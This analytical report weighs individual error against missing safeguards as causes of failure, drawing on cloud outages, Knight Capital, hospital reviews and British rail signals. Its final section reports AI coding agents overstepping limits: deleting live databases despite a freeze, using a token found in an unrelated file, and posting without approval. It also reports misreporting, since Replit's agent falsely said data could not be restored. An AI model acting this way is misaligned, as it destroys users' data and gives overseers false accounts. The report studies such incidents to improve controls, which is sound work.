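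Cloudflare claimed that this work would have avoided both outages of 2025. But in its own example, the November fault still reaches a small percentage of traffic before the system catches it. Cloudflare also wrote in the announcement that configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", so some may still do so.

No comparable outage appears to have followed. In late October 2026, Cloudflare's blog listed no review of its own outages newer than the one from February. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), a November survey of the year's major outages, also describes only the February outage at Cloudflare. Pingoru's *Cloudflare incident* (2026) records a smaller disruption on 22 June, when a cut fibre cable in eastern North America caused delays and errors. Staged releases can't prevent a cut cable, so that incident isn't evidence against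 them. In another small disruption, on 26 November, some requests to Cloudflare's customer dashboard failed, but according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026), its delivery of stored files continued to work.

### A mistyped command at Amazon and a missed server at Knight Capital

At Cloudflare, it is difficult to find one person whose slip set off an outage. Two older cases each begin with an obvious slip.

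On 28 February 2017, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were investigating a slow billing system in S3, its file storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an authorised employee following an established procedure ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more. BYU-SE's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an entry in a database of incidents, records that this brought down two parts of S3 and many services that depended on them. Slack and Trello were among the products that had problems. King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, wrote in Fortune that a typo was enough to cause the outage.

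Amazon instead concluded that the tool had let an employee remove too much capacity too quickly. It slowed the tool down, prevented it from taking any part of the system below its minimum capacity, and began checking its other tools for similar safeguards. Correctly identifying a typo as the trigger can therefore reveal little about what to repair.

Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update took effect on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, gives the official account. Knight used a program to divide large orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician updating the program failed to copy the new code to one of its servers, and nobody else checked. The old code on that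 server had once stopped sending small orders when it had filled the large one, but Knight had since moved this feature and never retested the code.

The server therefore kept sending orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares. Advisor.ca reported that an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails before the market opened. The emails mentioned the program and identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and did not act on them. The firm had a way to detect the fault, but it was too weak to work as a control.

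The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards against sending millions of erroneous orders and had not properly reviewed how well its controls worked. The firm paid $12 million to settle the charges. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists the ability to halt a system when it behaves abnormally among the controls at issue. That control would have limited the loss whatever mistake caused the malfunction, whereas a second technician would have helped only if the mistake was in the installation.

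### The hindsight objection

A sceptic can reply that these findings were inevitable, because investigators who know how a failure happened can always describe something that would have interrupted it. If a file with more than 200 features crashes a server, the missing control is a check on the number of features. If an employee mistypes a number, the missing control is a limit on that number. Since every failure happens despite whatever controls exist, "a control was missing" is true of every failure and so can't help anyone distinguish one cause from another.

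Suppose an operator can list 200 safeguards it lacks, and for each there is a 1% chance of an outage next year that only that safeguard would have prevented. On average, two such outages will occur. After each one, a reviewer will correctly report that the relevant safeguard was missing. But the operator could not have known in advance which safeguards it would need, and building all 200 might have cost far more than the outages.

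Reviewers also tend to compare a real system with an imaginary control that works perfectly. Real controls cost money, slow people down and sometimes fail. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein praised kill switches but noted that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can cause unforeseen failures. The December outage, which began with a kill switch, is an example.

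The same objection applies to individual error, since investigators can nearly always find somebody to fault. They can therefore offer either explanation after almost any failure, so being able to offer one is no reason to prefer it to the other.

Saying that a control was missing conveys almost no information unless one also names the control and claims that the organisation could and should reasonably have had it before the failure. Facts from before the failure can support or undermine that claim.

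### Three tests for a missing control

One test is whether anybody had proposed the control before the failure. An earlier incident review, a dated request or a regulation shows that people could see the need without hindsight. However, a team with a list of 1,000 suggestions will have suggested almost everything, so a proposal is stronger evidence if it had an owner and a deadline. The test is also too lenient on organisations that never look for risks, because they produce no proposals.

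A reviewer should also check whether the control already existed elsewhere in the organisation. If it did, staff knew how to build it and thought it worth the effort in at least one place. They may have had good reasons to leave it out of the system that failed, and the reviewer should ask what those reasons were.

The remaining test is whether comparable operators used the control. It can identify an organisation that neither proposed nor built a control that was ordinary practice in its field. Outsiders often can't apply the test because companies say little about their internal tools. It can also miss a control that a whole industry needs but lacks.

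A control can pass all three tests and still be irrelevant to the failure, so the reviewer must also show that it would have interrupted the actual sequence of events. The table applies the tests to controls that would plausibly have interrupted it.

| Failure and control | Proposed before the failure? | Already used elsewhere in the organisation? | Used by comparable operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
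| Cloudflare, 18 November: staged rollout of configuration | Not shown | Yes, for software | Not shown |
| Cloudflare, 5 December: staged rollout of configuration | Yes, after the November outage | Yes, for software | Not shown |
| Cloudflare, 20 February: staged rollout of address changes | Yes, in the December plan | Yes, for software | Not shown |
| Amazon S3: minimum-capacity check | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
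| Knight Capital: limits on erroneous orders | Yes, in a regulation | Not shown | Required, but use not shown |

The case against Cloudflare is much stronger for the December outage than for the November one. Before November, it had staged rollouts for software but could argue that configuration changes needed to move faster. By December, it had planned to change how it rolled out configuration and was already reviewing the system involved. The February outage also passes two tests, although by then Cloudflare was building the missing control, with a published deadline of the end of March.

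There is little evidence about other operators' practices. Financial Express reports that Microsoft applied configuration changes in phases while recovering from an incident in autumn 2026. But that was almost a year after Cloudflare's outages, and what a company does during a recovery may differ from its normal practice. To show that the test is met, a reviewer would need evidence that similar companies routinely staged configuration changes before November 2025.

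Knight's case is unusual because the law already required certain controls, so the judgment that a trading firm needed them doesn't depend on hindsight. Mondaq reports that the SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010 and that it took effect in 2011. The rule required firms with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceeded preset financial limits. It is weaker support for requiring a second technician to check each installation, because that is a different control and needs its own evidence.

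Amazon's minimum-capacity check passes none of the tests on this evidence. It was still a sensible repair, and engineers inside the company may know of earlier requests for it. But an outsider who says Amazon should have had the check before February 2017 is relying mainly on hindsight.

### Which outages get a public review

Most of these accounts exist because a company chose to publish them. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), Hochstein called Cloudflare's public reviews the most detailed in the industry. Cloudflare is prominent in discussions of missing controls partly because it publishes so much about its failures. A company that publishes nothing could have the same gaps or worse ones.

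Even Cloudflare reviews only a small share of its incidents in public. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026), which collects notices from the company's status page, counted 629 incidents from April to October 2026, with between 78 and 101 each month. Most notices describe minor or local problems. But Cloudflare's blog still listed no review of any Cloudflare outage after February, so readers can't tell whether those 629 incidents had similar causes.

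Companies that publish outage reviews may also prefer one kind of explanation. A company that reports a missing safeguard can reassure customers by promising to build it, and the practice of blameless review discourages it from criticising staff. Another company might prefer to blame a typo, because that suggests a rare accident in a sound system. Outsiders can seldom check the stated cause. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, independently observed when the November outage began and that the errors came from Cloudflare's servers, but it relied on Cloudflare's review for the underlying cause.

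Official investigations can have this problem too. The SEC charged Knight under a rule about firms' controls, so its investigators had to establish whether Knight's controls were adequate and had less reason to ask whether the technician made mistakes more often than colleagues did. Knight also settled without admitting or denying the findings, as Finance Magnates reported, so no court tested them. We therefore can't conclude from the failures at Cloudflare, Amazon and Knight that missing controls cause failures more often than individual error does.

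Cloudflare's admission in its review that the work from November was unfinished is good evidence, because the company had good reason not to disclose it. Its claim that the completed programme would have prevented both outages should be treated with more caution, because the company benefits if customers believe it.

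## Checking whether a fix prevented the next failure

Cloudflare claims that its repairs would have prevented two past outages. This is hard to test because nobody can go back and install the repairs earlier, but people can count how often similar failures happen after a fix. These counts are the strongest evidence on whether errors or missing controls matter more, because they measure how many failures each remedy prevents, regardless of the cause reviewers recorded.

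The two explanations predict different results from retraining and from adding a control. Suppose 20 engineers each make one error a year, and half of the errors cause failures. Retraining that stopped one engineer from making any more errors would prevent only 5% of the failures. A new control that caught half of the errors now getting through would prevent 50%. But if a single engineer made most of the errors, retraining that stopped her errors would prevent more failures than the control. A new control may also prevent nothing because it was badly built, even where a good one would have worked.

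### How hospitals rank corrective actions

In medicine, an incident review that looks for causes and recommends fixes is usually called a root cause analysis. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) is American guidance on how to do one. It includes a ranking of corrective actions that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from a similar ranking in workplace safety.

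| Class | Kinds of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, simpler or standardised processes, devices tested with users, forcing functions (designs that make the wrong action impossible), visible involvement by leaders | Tubing that fits only the correct device |
| Intermediate | Software changes, checklists, more staff, fewer distractions, training in a simulator, two people working independently | A computer alert when two drugs interact |
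| Weaker | Warnings, double checks, new policies, ordinary training | A memo telling nurses to check drip sites every two hours |

An action's class depends mainly on how much it relies on people remembering to do the task correctly. The special tubing works even if the nurse is exhausted and on her first night, whereas the memo helps only if she remembers it. The Foundation argues that retraining or disciplining one person may make that person less likely to repeat the error but does nothing about colleagues in similar circumstances. Training everybody is also weak because staff leave and memories of the incident fade. The Foundation accepts that training and policies are often necessary, but wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action.

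Some of the distinctions are subtle. Having two nurses calculate a dose independently is an intermediate action, but having one check the other's calculation is weaker, presumably because the second nurse has already seen an answer. At the online shop where an engineer deleted the live orders database, a memo about checking names would be weak. A confirmation prompt would be little better than the memo if it counts as a warning, but intermediate if it counts as a software change. Removing engineers' permission to delete live databases would be strong because it is a forcing function.

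The Foundation bases the ranking on principles from safety engineering, not on counts of later incidents. Its placement of leaders' involvement in the top class is not obvious, since leaders can forget things too. The guidance also rejects human error as a root cause and leaves blameworthy acts to a separate process, so reviews that follow it are as poor a guide to the role of individuals as Google's blameless reviews.

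The Foundation distinguishes between process measures and outcome measures for checking whether an action worked. If a hospital introduces a device to make staff use hand gel, a process measure might be whether staff use the gel in 95% of 100 observed patient encounters. An outcome measure might be whether infections spread by staff fall by 20%. Only the outcome measure can show that the device prevented harm, but results from the process measure are available much sooner.

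### What hospitals recommend after an investigation

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 reviews of serious events at a 750-bed American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of the reviews proposed solutions. Of their 499 proposals, 20.0% were for training, 19.6% for a change of process and 15.2% for reinforcing an existing policy. Changes to the physical environment or computer systems together made up only 9.4%.

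One review concerned a surgical sponge that staff had left inside a patient. The reviewers concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at two meetings. Over the eight years, the hospital reviewed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, and such cases continued throughout. It also had 13 errors in giving medication and nine operations or procedures at the wrong site.

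Kellogg and colleagues suggest that these events recurred because the proposed solutions were poor, which is plausible, but their evidence can't establish it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so the 25 cases amount to roughly one in 11,000 operations, and there might have been more without the training and reminders. The records listed what reviewers had proposed but not whether the hospital carried it out, and the study had no comparison group with stronger fixes. They also note that no trials have examined whether root cause analysis or its solutions work.

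Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, found a similar preference for weak fixes in Australia. They collected all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious events in Victoria's public health services from 2010 to 2015. An expert classified the 1,137 recommendations using the Veterans Affairs criteria. Only 8% were strong, 44% were medium and 48% were weak, and 72% of the reviews contained no strong recommendation. Despite the title, they measured the type of action recommended, not whether events recurred.

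A wider search produced much the same result. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, found 11 studies of hospitals' own investigations, with 4,579 recommendations that they could classify. Of these, 4.9% were strong actions and only 16 were for forcing functions. The 11 studies include those by Kellogg and Hibbert, so the review does not independently confirm their findings. Coders also classify actions differently. Lea and colleagues counted improving a policy as a medium action, whereas the Foundation puts new policies in the weaker class.

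Few of these studies reported whether failures recurred, and Lea and colleagues found little evidence that investigations or their recommendations improved safety. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) set out to evaluate the effectiveness of recommendations in 43 Hong Kong hospitals and institutes by grading them as strong, medium or weak. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* tracked whether Swedish hospitals adopted recommendations, but not how those recommendations affected patients. Researchers who judge a fix by its grade assume that the grading is right. These studies offer good evidence that hospitals mostly choose remedies aimed at people's behaviour, but little evidence that those remedies fail more often than redesign does.

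### Signals passed at danger on British railways

Railways offer better evidence because the industry measures drivers' errors separately from the danger those errors create. A signal passed at danger, or SPAD, occurs when a train passes a stop signal without permission. Eves recalled in *Railways* that British trains did this several hundred times a year, never deliberately, and that repeated inquiries recommended automatic train protection. According to *The Train Protection and Warning System*, a history by the project managers' association APM, SPADs led to fatal crashes at Purley, Cowden, Southall and Ladbroke Grove between 1989 and 1999.

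The industry rejected full automatic protection across the network because of its cost and adopted a cheaper interim system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). TPWS applies the brakes automatically when a train passes a red signal. *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (Train Protection Strategy Group, 2015) records that engineers completed the installation in 2003. TPWS eventually covered about 13,000 signals, or 42% of the network's total, with a focus on junctions where trains could collide.

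Most signals passed at danger (SPADs) are harmless, since the train usually stops within a safety margin of about 183 metres beyond the signal. The rail industry therefore estimates the risk of each one from the train's speed, type and number of passengers, and how likely it was to reach the point of conflict.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk from SPADs | March 2001 to September 2006 | Down about 80% |
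| Estimated risk from SPADs | September 2006 to December 2014 | Down a further 39% |
| SPADs per million train miles | December 2004 to December 2014 | Down 25%, from 1.10 to 0.82 |

The first figure comes from *Signals passed at danger*, by the British rail regulator, ORR, and the others come from the Strategy Group. ORR points out that train protection makes SPADs less dangerous but does not prevent them. If the control works, risk should therefore fall much more than drivers' errors do. The periods overlap only partly, so the figures can't show exactly how much of the fall in risk came from train protection and how much from fewer errors.

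While introducing TPWS, the railways also withdrew old Mark 1 carriages and paid more attention to why drivers pass signals. Withdrawing the carriages would lower the estimated risk even if every train overran by the same distance as before, because the estimate depends on the type of train. Comparing signals with and without TPWS would help separate its effect from those of the other changes, provided the comparison allowed for engineers having fitted it to the more dangerous signals first.

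Deaths would be a more direct measure than estimated risk, but fatal accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a fix worked. If they happened at random at an average rate of four a decade, there would be about a 14% chance of having none in the next five years, even with no improvement.

Signals can also have bad records. Railway News' *The Red Light Nightmare* reports that signal SN109 at Ladbroke Grove had eight SPADs (signals passed at danger) in six years, although the article is inconsistent about whether the 1999 crash was the eighth. A recommendation to reduce the approach speed and make the signal easier to see was still under review when the crash killed 31 people.

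Chance is a poor explanation for this record. Britain had about 31,000 signals, and if 500 SPADs a year had been spread over them at random, the average signal would have had 0.1 SPADs in six years. The chance that any signal would reach eight is far below one in a million. Differences in exposure could explain more of the record, because a driver can pass a signal at danger only when it is red. *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data* therefore treats the number of approaches to a red signal as the proper basis for comparison. A signal with 20 times the average exposure would still have only about one chance in 1,000 of reaching eight, although if there were hundreds of such signals, one might reach eight by chance.

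If eight different drivers passed SN109, the cause is more likely to be something about the signal than the individual drivers, just as the hospital is the more likely cause if a surgeon's successor has the same results. Railway News does not identify the drivers, so its count doesn't show whether any of them passed the signal more than once. The official accident report found failings in the design of the signalling, in how well drivers could see the signal and in driver training. Training doesn't fit neatly under either explanation.

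*Signals Passed at Danger*, a summary by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, states that the fall in risk from signals passed at danger (SPADs) has levelled off over the past 10 to 15 years. RSSB's analysts think drivers may be performing at the limit of human ability, and that further large reductions are unlikely without new technology. This supports the case for controls, but the risk could also have levelled off because the railways stopped finding better ways to train drivers or reduce their fatigue.

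### Why a bad year is usually followed by a better one

RSSB's *Train operations* singles out signals with two or more SPADs (signals passed at danger) in five years. If 300 SPADs a year were spread randomly across Britain's signals, about 35 signals would reach that threshold by chance, with about 70 SPADs in total. Over the next five years, those 35 signals would have fewer than two SPADs in total, on average. Even a change that had no effect, if made to those signals between the two periods, would therefore appear to have prevented more than 95% of their SPADs.

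When people choose a unit for attention because its result was extreme, its next result will probably be less extreme even if nothing changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because part of an extreme result is usually luck, which is unlikely to recur. Suppose a hospital group has 100 equally safe wards that average four incidents a year. In a typical year, about five wards will have eight or more incidents, and those wards will average 8.7. If managers send them a warning, their average should return to four the next year even if the warning has no effect. The warning will then seem to have cut incidents by 54%.

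If some wards are more dangerous than others, their incident counts will fall only part of the way to the average. Suppose a ward with nine incidents one year would average 6.5 the next without any intervention. The managers could randomly assign wards with nine incidents to a warning, a redesign or no action. These invented results show what they would learn.

| Action | Incidents before | Incidents after | Apparent reduction | Reduction compared with no action |
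|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 6.5 | 28% | – |
| Warning | 9.0 | 6.2 | 31% | 5% |
| Redesign | 9.0 | 3.0 | 67% | 54% |

The comparison with the untreated wards shows that warnings achieve about a tenth as much as redesign. Without it, a manager might reasonably conclude that they achieve almost half as much, at hardly any cost.

Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the benefit of warnings more than that of redesigns. A manager can send a memo the day after a bad month, just before the figures recover by themselves. A redesign may take 18 months, by which time incidents have already returned to normal and there is less room for visible improvement. Where a randomized trial is impossible, managers should compare the results with several years of earlier figures, not just with the bad year that prompted the fix.

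Regression to the mean is a smaller worry for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) than for a fix aimed at a few signals with bad records, because the railways installed TPWS at thousands of signals. But the national programme sped up after the Ladbroke Grove disaster, so some of the fall in risk could still be a return to normal after an unusually bad period.

### Following up fixes in software

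The large collections of incident reviews from Google and Microsoft offer little evidence about whether software repairs prevented repeat failures. They classify causes, and Dogga and colleagues describe some of the repairs that followed, but they don't compare how often failures recurred after different kinds of repair. AWS promises to publish a summary of every outage with a broad and significant effect on customers, including the contributing factors and the actions taken. Readers can search these summaries for repeats, but the summaries cover only the largest failures and can't show how many smaller ones a repair prevented.

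A large operator could do the comparison itself. It would record the type of each completed fix and the date it took effect, and decide in advance what counts as a repeat. It would then count repeats over a set period, such as a year, and divide by the number of changes released. If failures recurred after 20% of weak fixes and 10% of strong ones, the operator would need to follow about 200 fixes of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

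Teams may save their strongest fixes for their worst problems, so the operator should compare fixes for problems that had recurred about equally often before the fix. It also needs to separate failed fixes from unfinished ones. For example, Cloudflare hadn't finished the relevant work when its December 2025 outage occurred, so the outage couldn't show whether that work was effective.

### When controls fail or cause failures

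Even a well-chosen control may not prevent every failure. On 22 August 2007, a high-speed train passed a red signal near Didcot. According to the Department for Transport (2008), the Train Protection and Warning System operated correctly, but the train stopped only after running onto another line, just as a second train was clearing the junction. Nobody was hurt.

In the early years of TPWS, some drivers whose trains it had stopped reset it and carried on. The industry responded with driver training and a new cab display. The industry's risk model assumes that TPWS fails on 2% of the occasions when a train needs it. That figure covers faulty equipment, drivers who reset the system and continue, and equipment that somebody has wrongly switched off.

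Adding a second check may help less than expected. If one reviewer catches 90% of errors, two working independently should catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 70%, together they will catch 91%, hardly more than one careful reviewer. Controls also add parts that can break, as three large outages show.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers were doing routine maintenance on the network that links its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained that a command issued to assess the network's capacity unintentionally cut every connection. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, were still working but could no longer reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew their own addresses from the internet. That response makes sense when one site fails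 and others can take over, but here every site had lost its connection. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked for more detail about the audit tool, but Facebook declined to give any. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the command was a careless mistake or one most engineers would have made.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had a program that checked such updates before release, but a bug in the checker let this one pass.

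The AWS outage of October 2025 began in a set of programs that automatically update the network addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database service that many others depend on. InfoQ (2025) quotes AWS as saying that the root cause was a latent race condition, a hidden fault that appears only when programs act in a certain order. *AWS re:Invent 2025* summarises a talk in which Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described a locking mechanism in this system. Unusual delays in obtaining the lock led to a race between three of the programs, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

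The effects lasted more than 14 hours. A timeline on the blog Vonng, taken from AWS's summary, shows that DynamoDB had high error rates for about three hours. New virtual servers failed to start for eight hours, and from 05:30 failing health checks caused connection errors in the systems that distribute traffic. A health check is itself a control that identifies servers that aren't working so traffic can go elsewhere.

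| Outage | Part played by the software | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | The audit tool failed to block a harmful command | The command would still have cut the connections |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The checker passed a faulty update | The update would still have crashed the computers |
| AWS, 2025 | The automation left DynamoDB without addresses | This outage would not have happened, but AWS would have needed another way to update the addresses |

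The audit tool and the checker were therefore controls that failed to stop an outage but did not cause one. They could still have done harm if trusting them led engineers to take more risks, but nothing in these accounts establishes that it did. CrowdStrike's case is harder to classify because the whole product is a safeguard against attackers, and computers without it did not crash. The AWS case supports the objection best, although the automation manages hundreds of thousands of address records in each region, and staff who updated those by hand would also make errors.

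Defenders of controls can also reply that outage reviews are a biased sample, since a control that works leaves no outage to review. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 updates a year, of which 50 are faulty. It catches 45 and misses five, and twice a year a fault in the checker itself breaks something. The checker will appear in all seven incident reviews, and a manager may want to remove it. Without it, the company would have 50 failures. Judging the checker fairly requires counting the updates it correctly rejected, as well as the work it delays.

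### Removing the hazard instead of guarding it

Sometimes an operator can avoid this trade-off by removing the need for a control. Kellogg and colleagues describe a general preference in safety engineering for designing a hazard out, then guarding against it, and only then warning people about it. The Veterans Affairs ranking similarly classes removing unnecessary steps from a process as a strong action. Hospitals seldom propose simplifying a process, which accounted for only 14 of the 4,579 recommendations that Lea and colleagues classified.

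Removal is the better choice when the risky part serves little purpose. Knight Capital's runaway orders came from old code that was still on one of its servers. A check on every installation might have caught the mistake, but deleting the code once nobody needed it would have left nothing to activate. Removal also makes sense when people bypass a control so often that it no longer protects anything, or when several controls depend on the same component and can all fail at once.

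Removing a risky action is a poor choice when the action is useful and has no safer substitute. Trains have to approach red signals, and cloud companies have to change network addresses. Removing only a control, such as an annoying confirmation prompt, simplifies the system but leaves the hazard in place. Even a sensible removal can cause trouble later. If the online shop takes away every engineer's permission to delete live databases, somebody will eventually need to delete one urgently, perhaps because it contains stolen card numbers. The shop should decide in advance who can restore the permission and for how long, or an engineer will probably invent a workaround.

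## Assigning causes in AI agent incidents

Permission to delete live data also matters when an AI agent gives the command. Four incidents that happened in everyday use between July 2025 and April 2026 received wide press coverage. In three, an agent deleted, or reportedly deleted, something customers relied on. In the fourth, an employee acted on an agent's bad advice.

### Who the individual is

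At least three parties can make an individual error in an agent incident: the user who set the task, the engineer who granted the permissions, and the model that produced the harmful command. Suppose someone at the online shop asks an agent to clear out old test data, and it deletes the live orders database. The user made an error if the request was ambiguous. The engineer made one if he gave the agent access that the shop's rules forbid, and the model made one if the request was clear and the command did something else. All three can make errors in the same incident. A public statement that attributes an incident to "user error" often doesn't specify whether the error was the user's or the engineer's.

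A reviewer can apply the substitution test to an AI agent incident by asking whether another user would have worded the request the same way, whether another engineer would have granted the same access, and whether another model would have issued the same command. Choices built into the agent product or the platform, such as whether users can undo a deletion, are easier to treat as controls.

Unlike an employee, a model can run as thousands of copies at once, all with the same tendencies. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one risky task a day, and whoever does it makes a damaging error 0.1% of the time. That gives an average of one failure a day across all the companies. If one company's engineer becomes ten times as error-prone, the average rises to 1.009. If every company uses the same model and a new version is ten times as error-prone, the average rises to ten as soon as they all install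 it.

A correction to a model also reaches every copy that somebody updates. Retraining the careless engineer would prevent 0.009 failures a day, whereas correcting the model would prevent nine. The usual objections to retraining, that it leaves colleagues unchanged and wears off, are therefore weaker for a model. But the fault remains at companies that keep the old version, and a model that has learned to ask before deleting a database may still delete a storage volume without asking.

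Running many copies of one model also complicates the statistical tests. A model that does 60% of all agent work will appear in about 60% of agent incidents even if it is no worse than other models. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy of the same model does not count as substituting a different agent, and a second copy that reviews the first one's commands may miss the same mistakes.

### Replit's deleted database

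In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. According to the account on SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he restored it himself.

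The agent could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and customers, which SaaStr had not realised. The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit's software could not enforce it.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced separate test and live databases, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation to give it accurate information about restoring data. The separate databases and the documentation address the deletion and the false advice, but neither makes the agent obey a freeze. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would truly enforce one.

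Replit's *Development and production databases* states that the agent can now read the live database through a read-only copy but cannot change it. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, and those changes are applied to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them. The repair took much longer than the announcement suggested. Under an older system, a copied app shared its database with the original, and Replit did not shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the incident.

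Some commentators put part of the blame on the user. The Stack called the affair a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's claim about recovery. Lemkin more or less agreed, telling Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the claim. Challenging it would have shortened the incident, but the agent would still have deleted the database.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

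In December 2025 an outage affected Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers their spending. The public learned of it in February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account based on unnamed sources. Amazon replied with a public statement, and its spokespeople gave journalists further details.

| Question | Amazon's account | Unnamed people's account |
|---|---|---|
| How bad was it? | A brief event in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries | A 13-hour interruption |
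| What did Kiro do? | Neither confirmed nor denied a deletion | Chose to "delete and recreate the environment" |
| What access did it have? | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected | AI tools received the same permissions as their operators |
| Who had to approve? | By default, Kiro asks the user before acting | The engineers did not need the usual second person's approval |
| What was the cause? | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls | Engineers let the agent work without intervention |

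Both accounts describe an agent working with access that somebody should have restricted, so they agree on more than the headlines suggested. Amazon called this user error, but a role with overly broad permissions is also a weak control. Its statement doesn't make clear whether the user at fault was the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up the role.

Amazon argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This resembles a substitution test, but that test is used to judge whether others probably would have caused the outage, and Amazon's argument shows only that somebody else could have. If nine in ten engineers with the same access and the same problem would have left the environment alone, Kiro's choice made a large difference. If most would have deleted it, the model matters little. Either way, the role's broad permissions would have remained dangerous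 when the next person or agent used it.

Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, and the Financial Times reported that it also introduced staff training. The review requirement was probably not new, because the unnamed employees said that changes normally needed a second person's approval. If they are right, the control already existed elsewhere in the company, which is one test of whether Amazon could reasonably have had it in place. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The definition of a peer matters because another copy of the same model would be a poor reviewer.

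A disputed second incident is relevant to why such failures recur. The Financial Times quoted Amazon as saying that both incidents were user error, and three employees said that the earlier one involved a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the company was disputing where the incident happened, not whether it did. According to the employees, a second person's approval was not required in either incident. If two different tools failed while the same control was missing, that would suggest the missing control was the cause. However, this evidence comes only from unnamed sources, and the two tools may have shared a model.

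### Meta's data exposure

In a March 2026 incident at Meta, the agent's role was to give advice. The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report, wrote that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Futurism reports that the answer contained inaccurate information and that an employee followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

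A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that no user data was mishandled, that a disclaimer identified the author as a bot, and that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks".

The exposure would not have happened if the agent's answer had been correct, or if Meta's systems had blocked the change to people's access. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified contributing issues. Posting the answer to a forum was also an action, and according to the internal documents nobody had approved it. An approval step before posting would have helped only if the first engineer had spotted the mistake. A check on access changes could have stopped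 the exposure whether the bad advice came from an agent or a colleague.

The press reports don't describe a fix, so outsiders can't compare Meta's explanation with what it changed. Outsiders also can't apply the substitution test, because they don't know whether other engineers would have followed the advice.

### PocketOS and Railway's deletion command

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login details. It found an access token, which is a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete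 a storage volume that held live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, countered that narrower tokens existed. But he conceded that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Both accounts describe a customer who gave away more access than he meant to and an interface that made this easy.

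The missing control is easier to identify. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same instruction sent through Railway's API (its interface for other software) deleted the volume at once. Railway recovered the data, but PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that API deletions would also be reversible for 48 hours and gave the agent's deletion as the reason.

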